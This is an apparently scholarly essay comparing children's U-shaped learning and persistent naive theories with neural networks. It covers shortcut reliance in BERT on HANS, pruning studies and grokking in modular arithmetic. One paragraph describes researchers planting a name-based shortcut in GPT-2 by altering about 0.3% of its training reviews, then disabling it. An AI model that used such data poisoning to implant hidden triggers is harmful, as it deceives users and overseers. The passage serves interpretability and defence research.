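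In 1993, she and the philosopher Andy Clark argued that the networks of the time could model only the first part of the process. A network can learn to produce the right past tenses, but what it has learned remains implicit in how it works. They wrote that a network's learning ends there, while a person goes on to redescribe what they have learned. They suggested copying a trained network and deleting the least useful units from the copy, which would leave a simpler version to use elsewhere while the original kept working as before.

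Abrahamsen thought this promising but doubted it would be enough. A simple network merges the steps of a procedure into a single pass, and deleting units might not separate them again. Abrahamsen also found it hard to think of a new task for which a copy of a whole network would help. A child learning to name letters might reuse the input side of a network that recognises shapes and the output side of one that produces speech, but no existing network would have useful connections between the two.

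Abrahamsen also offered a rival explanation that required no new representations. In this example, an imaginary girl called Paloma knows what legs are before she develops a routine for drawing people. Later, she gains a general ability to apply that concept to her routine, so she can find the legs and leave one out. The routine itself hasn't changed. Abrahamsen admitted that a general ability should improve every skill at about the same time, which conflicts with Karmiloff-Smith's view that each area develops separately. The old routine survives on both accounts, so it makes little difference which is right when asking whether an old error could return.

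In 1987, McClelland presented a network that learned from examples and reproduced the order in which children come to consider weight and distance on a balance scale. Karmiloff-Smith told him afterwards that he had perhaps explained the implicit part but had missed the more important part. By 2021, he agreed that standard networks do not explicitly represent or manipulate their own knowledge.

McClelland thought that his work with Andrew Lampinen had begun to fill the gap. In their design, a list of numbers represents a strategy, and one network converts the list into the connection strengths of a second network, which plays a game. A third network learned to turn the list for winning a game into a list for losing it, and could then do the same for games on which it had not practised this change. Another process could now alter the strategy, much as an older child can alter a drawing. But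 Lampinen had to set up the transformation, whereas Karmiloff-Smith thought that children begin recoding on their own. McClelland wrote that no existing network architecture had captured that ability.

### The comparison with double descent

Neural networks also have a U-shaped curve, called *double descent*, in which error on new examples may fall, rise and then fall again as the number of parameters grows. Said (2023) asks whether this resembles what happens in children in *Double descent in human learning*.

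The rise occurs when a model has just enough parameters to fit its training examples exactly. In the simplest case, a model multiplies each feature of an example by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the right answer is always 1 and the only training example has a first feature of 0.1. A model that uses only this feature needs a weight of 10 to fit the example, so it answers 10 when a new example has a first feature of 1.

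Adding a second feature, equal to 1 in both examples, gives the model a second weight. Many pairs of weights fit the training example, and the usual training methods tend towards the pair with the smallest sum of squares, here about 0.10 and 0.99. With these weights, the larger model predicts about 1.09 for the new example. The extra parameter reduced the error by allowing smaller weights.

Said sees a closer parallel with a version in which the model stays the same size and the number of training examples grows. As children hear more verbs, they move from memorising them to using a rule, much as a model goes from having more parameters than examples to having fewer, with error peaking in between.

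But the two curves measure different things. In double descent, a model's overall error rises, whereas children usually get worse only at particular tasks. A child who starts saying "goed" is also getting better at regular verbs, and the centre rule still works for even blocks. In the calculation above, the large error comes from an extreme weight, not from applying a sound rule too widely. And when a double descent curve compares models of different sizes, no single learner gets worse and then recovers.

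Double descent therefore doesn't support the idea that an old heuristic survives inside a larger model. Said adds that deep networks can also get temporarily worse at particular tasks without the overall peak in error, which more closely matches what happens in children.

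## Naive physics and biology in educated adults

The balancing experiments did not show whether an old belief survives once a child has learned better. Researchers have since studied this question in adults, using beliefs from many areas of science. Young children tend to think that the sun circles the Earth, that plants are not alive and that air is empty space. Psychologists call such sets of beliefs *naive* or *intuitive theories*. These theories work well enough in daily life but contradict the science children later learn at school.

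### True or false, as fast as possible

Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, asked 65 students to judge 200 statements about nature as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy. The statements came in groups of four, such as these:

| Statement | Naive theory | Science |
|---|---|---|
| The moon revolves around the Earth | true | true |
| The sun revolves around the moon | false | false |
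| The sun revolves around the Earth | true | false |
| The Earth revolves around the sun | false | true |

In all ten areas of science, students made more errors on counterintuitive statements, like the last two, than on intuitive ones, like the first two. Their accuracy averaged 63% on the counterintuitive statements, compared with 84% when science and intuition agreed. Counterintuitive statements also took them about 0.4 seconds longer, when answers usually took three to four seconds, and the delay remained when the researchers counted only correct answers. If learning science had erased the naive theories, these statements should have been no harder than the intuitive ones.

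The full study, published in 2012, tested 150 students on 200 such statements, Scientific American reported. It covered 50 concepts and found signs of conflict for 86% of them, according to *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan* (Shtulman and Harrington, 2016). *Competing Explanations of Competing Explanations* (Shtulman and Legare, 2020) put the study's effect sizes at 0.91 for accuracy and 0.74 for speed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

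Shtulman and Valcarcel expected less conflict over ideas that people correct early in life, such as those about germs and fractions, than over ideas they correct later, such as those about evolution and mechanics. The 2011 accuracy figures fit this, with a gap of 19 percentage points for early topics and 23 for late ones. The evidence on speed is unclear. The average delays in the paper's text are 375 milliseconds for early topics and 507 for late ones, but the figures in its table average 376 and 300. Shtulman and Harrington's students also had a longer average delay for early topics (410 milliseconds) than for late ones (320), entirely because of fractions.

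Errors alone are weak evidence of masking. The students in 2011 correctly judged only 47% of the counterintuitive statements about evolution and 50% of those about mechanics, which is no better than chance. Many of them had probably never mastered the scientific theory, in which case there was nothing to mask the naive one. Testing people who know the science gives better evidence.

### Professors and physicists

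Shtulman and Harrington compared 104 students with 48 older adults, whose average age was 65. The two groups were equally accurate, but counterintuitive statements delayed the older adults by 0.69 seconds and the students by 0.36. The older adults were slower on every kind of statement, which explains part of the difference. But their delay was also longer relative to the time they took on intuitive statements, at about 16% compared with 10% for the students. If naive theories faded with disuse, the delay should have been shorter in the older adults, who had had four more decades to lose them.

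Ten of the older adults were science professors. Their accuracy was 9 points lower on counterintuitive statements than on intuitive ones, compared with 13 points for humanities professors and 20 for the other older adults. They also took 0.46 seconds longer on the counterintuitive statements, compared with 0.82 and 0.72 for the other two groups. Shtulman and Harrington treated these delays as comparable because the differences were not statistically significant, but a study with ten science professors could easily miss a real difference. Shtulman and Young (2024) also point out, in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, that the professors judged statements on subjects from optics to illness, and each was an expert in only some of them.

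Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy and colleagues (2021), in *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics*, avoided that problem by testing 25 physicists on physics. The researchers paired each statement that contradicted a naive idea with one about the same concept for which the naive idea gave the right answer. The physicists' accuracy fell from 96.3% on the intuitive statements to 80.6% on the counterintuitive ones, and their average response time rose from 3.54 to 4.18 seconds. In biology, where they had only basic training, the delay was less than half as long. These results give no sign that a doctorate removes the conflict between naive and scientific ideas. They also don't show that expertise makes it worse, because the researchers had not matched the biology statements to the physics ones.

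The physicists did the task in a brain scanner. Counterintuitive physics statements produced more activity in parts of the frontal lobe that help people suppress a habitual response. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues took this as evidence that physicists still have to suppress naive ideas, but warned that inferring a mental process from brain activity is risky because one region can serve several processes. Frontal regions also contribute to attention and working memory, so any difficult statement might activate them. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, counterintuitive physics statements did not produce more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, which helps detect errors and conflict. The scans are compatible with masking, but they add little to the evidence from errors and delays.

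### When childhood answers return

If a scientific theory masks a naive one, anything that makes the scientific theory harder to use, such as time pressure, should bring back the naive answers. Shtulman and Harrington describe experiments in which Deborah Kelemen and colleagues asked educated adults to judge explanations of natural events. The adults tended to accept statements such as "the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life" when hurried, but tended to reject them when they had time to think. Even professional physicists, when hurried, accepted that moss forms around rocks to stop soil erosion.

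Hurrying makes people careless in general, so it matters which errors they make. Shtulman and Lombrozo, in *Bundles of Contradiction*, report that hurried adults were worse at rejecting false explanations based on purpose than false explanations based on mechanism, such as the claim that zebras have black stripes because they eat coal. Young children favour explanations based on purpose, so time pressure brought back a childhood tendency. The same adults would presumably have rejected those explanations given a few more seconds, which is too little time to unlearn and relearn a theory.

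Alzheimer's disease weakens the scientific theory for much longer. Deborah Zaitchik and Gregg Solomon asked patients what it means for something to be alive. The patients were more likely to mention movement than any biological property, such as eating or growing. They tended to judge the sun and wind alive, and flowers and trees not alive, as young children do. Healthy people of the same age gave biological answers. The patients did as well as healthy people on equally demanding tasks about physical objects, so they didn't seem to be failing at reasoning in general. In another study, patients were more willing than healthy older adults to accept that rain exists so that plants and animals have water. Patients had no time limit in either study.

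This closely resembles the calculation in the first section, where weakening the correction brought back an error that had disappeared. But a patient who has lost the biological concept of life might instead work out a new answer from what is easy to see, as children originally did. Animals move and trees do not, so the same wrong answer could return even if the old theory had gone. The delays in healthy adults are some evidence against this, because they suggest that the naive answer competes with the scientific one even in people whose scientific understanding is intact, but this argument depends on what causes the delays.

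None of these tests can detect whether scientific reasoning reuses naive theories, because researchers can't switch off a physicist's naive theory of motion and check whether the scientific one still works.

### Other explanations for the delay

Differences in length or reading difficulty do not explain the delay in the study of physicists, because the two kinds of statement had almost the same average number of words and syllables and were about equally easy to read. A general tendency to answer "false" cannot explain it either, because Shtulman and Harrington found the delay both for true statements that seem false and for false statements that seem true.

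Perhaps people are less used to hearing the words in counterintuitive statements together. Many people agree that cows drink milk, although adult cows drink water, because "cow" and "milk" go together so often. Shtulman and Legare tested this explanation with 134 students, using statements about living things and matter. For each statement, they counted how often its subject and property appeared in the same document in a large database of publications. They also asked students to rate how well each subject fitted the naive theory. For statements about life, students rated whether the subject moves on its own, has goals and senses its surroundings. For statements about matter, they rated whether people can see, feel and lift the subject.

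The ratings explained 35% of the variation in accuracy between statements and 26% of the variation in speed, while the word counts explained only 10% and 5%. Each measure explained nearly as much after the researchers controlled for the other, so unfamiliar wording plays some part but probably not the main one. Shtulman and Legare acknowledge that the comparison favoured the ratings, because these came from the same students who judged the statements, whereas the word counts came from published documents, which may not reflect everyday speech.

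More seriously, the ratings may measure how typical an example is. People take longer to agree that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is, although children don't have a theory that penguins aren't birds. Coral is an atypical living thing, and a comet resembles living things because it moves. A person with a single, correct concept of life might therefore hesitate over both. Shtulman and Lombrozo concede that speed and accuracy are only indirect evidence for two coexisting theories, and that the conflict might lie within a single theory. They rely on the agreement between many kinds of evidence, including the errors of Alzheimer's patients.

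People might also hesitate because a statement is ambiguous. In everyday use, "weight" often means how heavy something feels, so someone who knows the physics may still wonder which meaning is intended in "air has weight." Shtulman and Legare reply that even scientists show the delay, and that it persists after people are trained on which meaning to use. But even a scientist could dispute some of the statements. The test counts "fire is composed of matter" as false, although flames consist largely of hot gas. Items like this could lower experts' scores and slow their responses even if no naive theory is interfering.

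The controls therefore rule out sentence length and a bias towards "false" as causes of the delay, and make unfamiliar wording unlikely as the main cause. They do not show whether the delay comes from a surviving naive theory or from the difficulty of judging an untypical example. Old errors return under time pressure and in Alzheimer's disease, which is better evidence for masking than the delay is.

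### Which answer comes first?

Shtulman and Harrington suggest that the naive explanation interferes with the scientific one, so people must inhibit it first. Feeney and Travers, in *Are naïve and scientific theories accessed by reasoning processes sequentially*, tested the timing by recording how people moved a mouse cursor while answering 200 questions. If the naive answer came to mind first, the cursor should have moved towards it before the scientific answer had any effect. People were again slower when the two theories disagreed, but the naive theory did not influence their movements earlier than the scientific one.

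This is evidence against a fixed sequence in which people think of the naive answer, suppress it and only then find the scientific one. It is compatible with masking, which requires only that the naive answer still has some influence. Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network also worked without such a sequence.

*The roles of switching and inhibition in adult counterintuitive scientific thinking*, a study of 167 adults, also found that counterintuitive items were harder, but its results suggest that the ability to switch between ideas may matter more than the ability to inhibit them.

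### Whether teaching and practice help

Shtulman and Young tried to reduce the conflict. In their first experiment, 100 students judged statements about life and matter. Between statements, some students saw scientific images, such as force diagrams before statements about weight, some saw everyday images, such as dumbbells, and others saw no images. The scientific images made students slightly more accurate but no faster.

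In the second experiment, 138 students took a seven-minute tutorial on either life or matter, which explained the science and corrected common misconceptions. The accuracy gap between intuitive and counterintuitive statements shrank from 10 percentage points to 4 in the subject they had studied, but did not shrink in the other subject. The delay for counterintuitive statements fell from 138 to 101 milliseconds, but it fell by about as much in the subject students had not studied. The delay had also begun to shrink before the tutorial, so practice with the task caused the drop.

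Shtulman and Young call that reduction minuscule, although a few hundred statements cut the original delay by about a quarter. Their experiment doesn't show how much further longer practice would reduce the delay, and the physicists' results suggest that years of professional work do not eliminate it. The tutorial led people to give the scientific answer more often, and extra time to think had a similar effect in Kelemen's experiments. Neither result suggests that people stopped being drawn to the naive answer.

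The naive theories may persist because people keep using them. Shtulman and Lombrozo give the example of a home thermostat, which many people treat as a valve that lets in more heat the further they turn it. A thermostat actually switches the heating on and off to hold a set temperature. The valve theory would mislead someone repairing the heating, but it often works for someone running it, and may even work better than a correct theory that leaves out draughts and uneven heating. Everyday experience also keeps supporting other naive theories, since a coat feels as if it produces heat and the sun appears to cross the sky.

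## Word overlap in models that judge whether one sentence follows from another

Researchers can switch off parts of a neural network, though they can't switch off a physicist's naive theory of motion. One of the most informative experiments of this kind used a model that does *natural language inference*, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

"The president advised the doctor" doesn't follow from "The doctor advised the president", although both sentences contain the same words. A model that answers "follows" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second will get this pair wrong. But this shortcut usually works in MNLI, a standard collection of about 393,000 training pairs. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 pairs where it gives the right answer and 261 where it doesn't. In 133 of these exceptions,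 a word like "not" appears only in the first sentence. A model could therefore get about half the exceptions right by learning a second shortcut about negation while still using the first.

### The HANS test

McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS to expose the shortcut. It has 30,000 pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first, and in half of them the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. Some of these misleading pairs rearrange the words, as in the example of the doctor and the president. Others copy an unbroken stretch of the first sentence, such as "the actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced", or a whole clause, such as "the artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". The nouns are nearly interchangeable, so a model can't do well just by judging which sentence sounds plausible.

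BERT scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test and was nearly always right on HANS when the second sentence did follow from the first. It scored 0% on pairs where the second sentence swapped the first's subject and object. Crowdworkers averaged only 76% on HANS, but they did about equally well whether the right answer was "follows" (75%) or not (77%), so relying on word overlap probably didn't cause their errors.

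BERT probably had the grammatical knowledge it needed, since the same version did well at matching verbs to their subjects. McCoy and colleagues concluded that training on MNLI had not taught it how to use that knowledge. When they added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS. But retraining could introduce a new shortcut. In one experiment, they left out pairs such as "The lawyer was advised by the actor" and "The actor advised the lawyer", where the second sentence does follow from the first. BERT then got every such pair wrong, probably because it had learned that nothing follows from a passive sentence.

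### The nine heads in every pruned network

Bhaskar and colleagues studied a copy of BERT that had largely overcome the shortcut on swapped sentences, scoring 86.7% on them and 83.3% on the ordinary test. Its accuracy on the ordinary test levelled off early in fine-tuning, while accuracy on the misleading pairs rose much later.

They then used *pruning* to find smaller networks within this one. They searched for attention heads and whole feed-forward layers (the parts that process each position separately) that they could disable while keeping the answers close to the full model's. They replaced each disabled part's output with its average and left the model's parameters unchanged. They repeated the search from 12 random starting points, first disabling half of the parts and then 70%.

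With half of BERT's parts disabled, all 12 networks stayed within about three percentage points of the full model on the ordinary test but differed greatly on HANS. One scored 41.4% on swapped sentences and 18.0% on sentences with "if", while another scored 19.5% and 50.2%. With 70% disabled, the networks still scored 74–76% on the ordinary test but failed almost all the misleading pairs. A small network that behaved like the shortcut was therefore enough for much of BERT's performance on the ordinary test.

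Nine attention heads appeared in all 24 pruned networks, both those that followed the shortcut and those that partly overcame it. Twelve random selections of 30% of BERT's heads would share fewer than 0.0001 heads on average. This overlap is evidence against the idea that BERT contained separate networks for the shortcut and the better method, and that the second had won. In that case, the two groups of pruned networks should have had few heads in common. Researchers have proposed this kind of competition to explain sudden improvements in small networks that learn arithmetic.

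Bhaskar and colleagues also pruned copies of the model saved during fine-tuning. The same nine heads were already in the pruned networks just before accuracy on the misleading pairs began to rise. At each stage, they measured the model's *effective size*, the size of the smallest pruned network that came within three percentage points of the full model's accuracy. This size stayed roughly constant for the ordinary test but rose steeply for the misleading pairs as accuracy on them improved. Under competition, it should have fallen as the model settled on one compact method. BERT seems to have kept its early heads and added others.

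Bhaskar and colleagues call these nine heads the *heuristic core* because every pruned network contained them, even those that followed the shortcut. Four of the nine link words that appear in both sentences, and the others mostly attend to neighbouring words or to the marker between the sentences.

### Why removing the heads makes the model worse

As the first section noted, disabling three of the core heads nearly wiped out BERT's accuracy on swapped sentences. Disabling most of the nine one at a time also lowered it. These accuracies include the largest single effect and an exception:

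| Disabled heads | Ordinary test | Swapped sentences | Sentences with "if" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% | 33.0% |
| One outside the core (average) | 83.2% | 86.2% | 33.5% |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 21.2% |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 41.1% |
| Three core heads in layers 2, 3 and 4 | 80.4% | 3.6% | 20.1% |

Disabling the three heads together lowered BERT's score by only 2.9 points on the ordinary test but by 83.1 points on swapped sentences, more than the sum of the drops from disabling each one separately. The heads BERT added later must therefore depend on these three, so this is a case of reuse.

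A better method would plausibly still need the shortcut's word matching. To compare "The doctor advised the president" with "The president advised the doctor", a model can first match each word with its counterpart and then check whether the matched words play the same role. The shortcut stops after the matching, but the role check can't be done without it. Bhaskar and colleagues did not trace the computation in this detail, but their results fit this explanation.

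Without the three heads, the model still answered "follows" for 96.4% of the swapped sentences, so those heads were not the shortcut's only source. The other core heads or the feed-forward layers, which pruning never removed, may also favour that answer. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the better method depends on the early heads than that those heads caused the error.

Not every core head fits the pattern, either. Disabling head 10 in layer 10 raised accuracy on sentences with "if" from 33.0% to 41.1%, as we would expect if the heuristic were masked, but lowered the score on the ordinary test by 1.8 points. BERT may reuse some parts of the old heuristic and have to outweigh others.

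Disabling a shortcut can work when the correct method doesn't need it. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted a shortcut in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by putting one actor's name in some positive film reviews and another's in some negative ones, altering about 0.3% of the training reviews. The model learned to rely on the names, and putting the misleading name in a review lowered its accuracy by an average of 30 points. After the researchers disabled the few attention heads that turned the names into verdicts, the misleading names lowered accuracy by only 6 points, and accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point. An actor's name is irrelevant to a reviewer's opinion, but comparing two sentences usually requires noticing which words they share.

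For word overlap, changing how a model is trained has worked better than removing parts of it. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with ordinary fine-tuning was 9.5% accurate on misleading pairs with rearranged words. A training method that discouraged shortcuts raised this to 54.3%, although results varied widely between runs, and lowered accuracy on the ordinary test by about one point. Mendelson and Belinkov had earlier found that such training makes word overlap easier to read from BERT's internal states. This also fits reuse, since a model that compares matched words has to keep track of them.

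### Larger models and longer training

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, found that models "adopt the lexical overlap heuristic at early training stages" and later abandon it. They fine-tuned two sizes of BERT and of RoBERTa, a similar model with better pretraining, and tested them after one and six passes through the MNLI training data. They measured reliance on the shortcut by subtracting accuracy on the misleading HANS pairs from accuracy on the pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer. These are medians over six runs, using only the pairs with rearranged words:

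| Model | Passes | Ordinary test | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% | 93.7 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9% | 91.1% | 27.6% | 63.5 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9% | 99.4% | 9.7% | 89.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% | 21.2 |
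| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% | 18.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% | 4.2 |

The gap shrank with both model size and training, while scores on the ordinary test barely changed. But a smaller gap does not always mean better judgement. BERT-base's average accuracy on the two kinds of pair rose only from about 50%, which is chance, to 53%. The main change was that it answered "follows" less often, whether or not that was right. RoBERTa-base improved from about 55% to 87% on the same measure, so it had learned to tell the two kinds of pair apart.

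Larger models didn't always have smaller gaps. On a test of whether two questions with the same words mean the same thing, the gap after six passes was 68.2 for RoBERTa-base and 70.9 for RoBERTa-large.

Bandel and colleagues suspect that larger models learn more from rare examples, such as the fewer than one in a thousand MNLI pairs that contradict the overlap shortcut. To test this, they measured how well models predicted text before any fine-tuning. The larger models' *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 4–8% lower than the smaller models' on common kinds of sentence and 15–33% lower on unusual ones. This supports their explanation but doesn't show that the same ability helped the models with the misleading pairs.

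These results are compatible with reuse because the two studies measured different things. Bandel and colleagues observed that models stop giving the shortcut's answers. Bhaskar and colleagues saw a similar late improvement in BERT-base, but also found that the model still needed the early heads, so it had kept some of the shortcut's components after it stopped using the shortcut to answer.

"Abandon" can also be misleading for larger models. RoBERTa-large got 81.4% of the misleading pairs right after a single pass, so it may never have relied on the shortcut as heavily as RoBERTa-base did. It is a separate network, and its accuracy doesn't show whether it built similar heads and reused them.

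Bhaskar and colleagues repeated their analysis on RoBERTa-base. They found 11 shared heads, and effective size again rose with accuracy on the misleading pairs. Disabling the most important of these heads lowered accuracy on swapped sentences from 99.4% to 89.8%. In GPT-2, disabling some shared heads lowered accuracy on sentences with "if" by up to 13 points, but disabling others raised it by up to 10. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may combine shortcuts that favour "follows" with others that favour the opposite answer.

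### Models above 7 billion parameters

All these models are small by current standards. Bhaskar and colleagues urge caution in applying their results to models with 7 billion or more parameters, because those models may overcome the shortcut differently.

Tests of models' answers alone show that the shortcut can persist well above that size. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested Meta's Llama 2 chat models on HANS in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* When the prompt included three solved examples and asked for an immediate answer, the 70-billion-parameter model got all the rearranged pairs right when the second sentence followed from the first, but only 3.6% of them right when it didn't. The 7-billion-parameter model did better on those misleading pairs, getting 75.3% right. When the examples included reasoning and the 70-billion-parameter model wrote out its own, its accuracy rose to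 66.2% on the misleading pairs but fell to 78.2% on the others. Reasoning doesn't change a model's parameters, so it can at most have masked the shortcut.

With every type of prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly judged at least 99% of the misleading pairs in which the second sentence rearranged words from the first. But it scored only 61–74% on the misleading pairs in which the second sentence copied an unbroken stretch of the first.

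*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters before any fine-tuning. Accuracy on HANS was poor without solved examples but rose sharply when the prompt included some, and larger models did better. The researchers also trained two similar models of their own, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and found little or no text from HANS in the training data. The two studies used different models and prompts, which may explain why the effect of size differed.

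Further training can also make the error return. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on MNLI, then trained it on pairs chosen so that the word-overlap shortcut always worked. Its accuracy on pairs where the shortcut fails fell towards zero. The old heuristic may have resurfaced, or the model may have learned a new one from the chosen pairs. Training on unselected pairs written by another copy of the model did not consistently have this effect.

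*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) looked inside four more recent large language models. It found that who did what to whom only weakly influenced how the models represented whole sentences, though some attention heads captured this information reliably. Such heads could supply the second step of the better method, but their presence doesn't show what the models depend on.

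*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) scaled the output of attention heads that handle one kind of grammatical relationship in Google's Gemma 3 1B. Multiplying the output by 1.5 raised accuracy on HANS from 52.3% to 54.9%, and multiplying it by 0.8 lowered accuracy to 51.6%. The effect is small, and the model has only about 1 billion parameters, well below the size in question.

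None of these studies disabled the heads that match repeated words in a model above 7 billion parameters. If disabling them made the model worse at swapped sentences, that would suggest the model reuses these heads, while an improvement would suggest the heuristic is only masked. If performance stayed the same, the result would be harder to interpret, because other parts of the model might compensate for the disabled heads.

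## Arithmetic: memorised answers and rules of thumb

BERT's word-matching heads remained because its better method depended on them. The clearest case of a network discarding its first method is a much smaller transformer that learned a single kind of sum. It began by memorising a table of answers. This is not strictly a rule of thumb, but it fails in the same way, giving right answers for the examples seen in training and wrong ones for most others.

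### Addition on a circle

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 from any total of 113 or more. For example, 100 + 50 makes 150, so the answer is 37. Using the numbers 0 to 112, there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 addition problems. The network made many passes through 30% of these problems in training, and the researchers tested it on the rest.

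The model soon got every training sum right, but its accuracy on unseen sums stayed low. After about 10,000 *epochs*, or passes through the training sums, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the final method from the network's weights. The network turns each number into a set of angles, where a becomes w_k a, with w_k = 2πk/113 for a few whole numbers k. It stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them using identities from school trigonometry, such as:

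cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Here x is the angle for a and y the angle for b, so x + y is the angle for their sum. The logit for each possible answer c is then roughly

logit(c) ≈ Σ_k α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c))

where α_k is the weight of each wave. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so every wave peaks at the right answer.

The network needs several waves because a single wave may barely separate neighbouring answers. With k = 1, the right answer 37 would score 1 and the wrong answer 38 would score 0.998. This network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If each of those five waves had a weight of 1, 37 would score 5 and 38 would score about −2.

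The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the network perform much worse, whereas deleting all the frequencies outside those five made it perform slightly better.

### Three phases of training

Nanda and colleagues turned these two kinds of deletion into measures they could apply throughout training. Both use the *loss*, which is lower when a network gives more probability to the right answers. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain, so it measures how well the trigonometric method works alone. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training sums when only those five frequencies are removed, so it measures how well the network can answer from memory.

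| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on new sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

A *circuit* here is a group of parts that together carry out a computation. The trigonometric circuit formed well before the network could answer new sums, so in the middle phase memorised answers hid a better method, much as the centre rule hid children's ability to balance blocks by feel. Someone who tested only the network's answers at epoch 9,000 would have concluded that it had only memorised its training sums.

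By the end, the memorised solution had almost entirely gone. If it had only been masked, deleting the five frequencies would have left the network able to answer its training sums from memory, and excluded loss would have stayed low. A trace of something else did remain, since deleting every other frequency cut the loss from about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.7 × 10⁻⁷, but both losses are so small that it could hardly have affected any answers.

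### Why a penalty on large weights deletes a memory

Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without *weight decay* or some other form of *regularization*, a constraint that discourages a network from fitting its training data in needlessly complicated ways. Weight decay adds a penalty for large parameters, so training minimises

L = L_error + (α/2)‖θ‖²

where L_error is the ordinary loss, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

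*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains why this favours the general method. A network that already gets every training sum right can still lower L_error by producing larger logits, which make it more confident. Larger logits usually need larger parameters, which raise the penalty. A circuit is more *efficient* if it produces the same logits with smaller parameters, so training strengthens the more efficient circuit and weakens the other.

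A memorising circuit must store more for each new training sum, while the trigonometric circuit can handle new sums without storing anything extra. So above some critical number of training sums, the trigonometric circuit is more efficient. The network memorises first only because memorising is quicker to learn.

To check this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorised, and others on so many real sums that they relied on the general method. As the number of sums grew, the memorising networks needed larger parameters to produce the same logits, while the networks using the general method did not.

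Varma and colleagues showed in a simplified model that the less efficient circuit can either disappear or only shrink. In this model, a circuit with output strength s has parameters of size s^(1/κ)P, where P is their size at strength 1 and κ is roughly the number of layers that contribute to the output. The penalty grows with the square of the parameters' size.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two circuits' strengths must add up to 10, and that P is 1 for the general circuit and 2 for the memorising one. If κ = 2, each unit of strength adds a penalty of 1 for the general circuit and 4 for the memorising one, so the total is lowest when the memorising circuit is dropped altogether. If κ = 1, the penalty depends on the square of the strength. The general circuit alone then has a penalty of 10² = 100, but a mixture of 8 from the general circuit and 2 from the memorising one has a penalty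 of 8² + 4 × 2² = 80. The memorising circuit would then survive but be masked, because on a new sum it would push towards a wrong answer with a strength of 2 against the general circuit's 8.

Real networks can also end up with a mixture. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on sets of sums near the critical size. By the end, at least six could clearly solve some but not all new sums, and one of these got 83% right.

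The change can also be reversed. Varma and colleagues took a network that had learned the general method from all the sums and continued training it on only some of them. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the remaining sums fell to nearly zero. This happened at about the same subset size regardless of the strength of weight decay. The theory predicted this, because the strength of weight decay does not affect which circuit is more efficient.

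This reversal, called *ungrokking*, doesn't show that the old memory had stayed hidden in the network, because further training could have built a new one. Removing the memory therefore protects a model against unfamiliar prompts, but not against further training on different data.

### How much depends on weight decay

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks on modular addition using various rules for updating their weights. Some rules preserved weights that weight decay would have removed. Networks trained with those rules fitted their training sums but stayed near zero accuracy on new ones for 15,000 epochs. Across nine set-ups, the amount of surplus weight remaining separated the networks that grokked from those that did not, with no overlap. This is good evidence that removing surplus weight matters, and that applying weight decay isn't enough if the surplus remains.

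Varma and colleagues concede that their explanation is incomplete, because other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, though it is slower and harder to produce. They suspect that training without weight decay also favours efficient circuits, but more weakly.

Keeping the general method may not require weight decay either. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) reports that a network that had already grokked kept its accuracy after weight decay was switched off. But *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks that trained without weight decay for about ten million steps on the same data and eventually stopped generalising. Varma and colleagues' account does not predict this collapse, since it assumes weight decay.

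### When memory and method coexist

Memorised answers can also survive because fitting the training data requires them. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition after replacing some of the training answers with random ones. With 35% of the answers replaced and no regularisation, a network could reproduce nearly all the wrong answers it had been trained on and still get nearly every new sum right.

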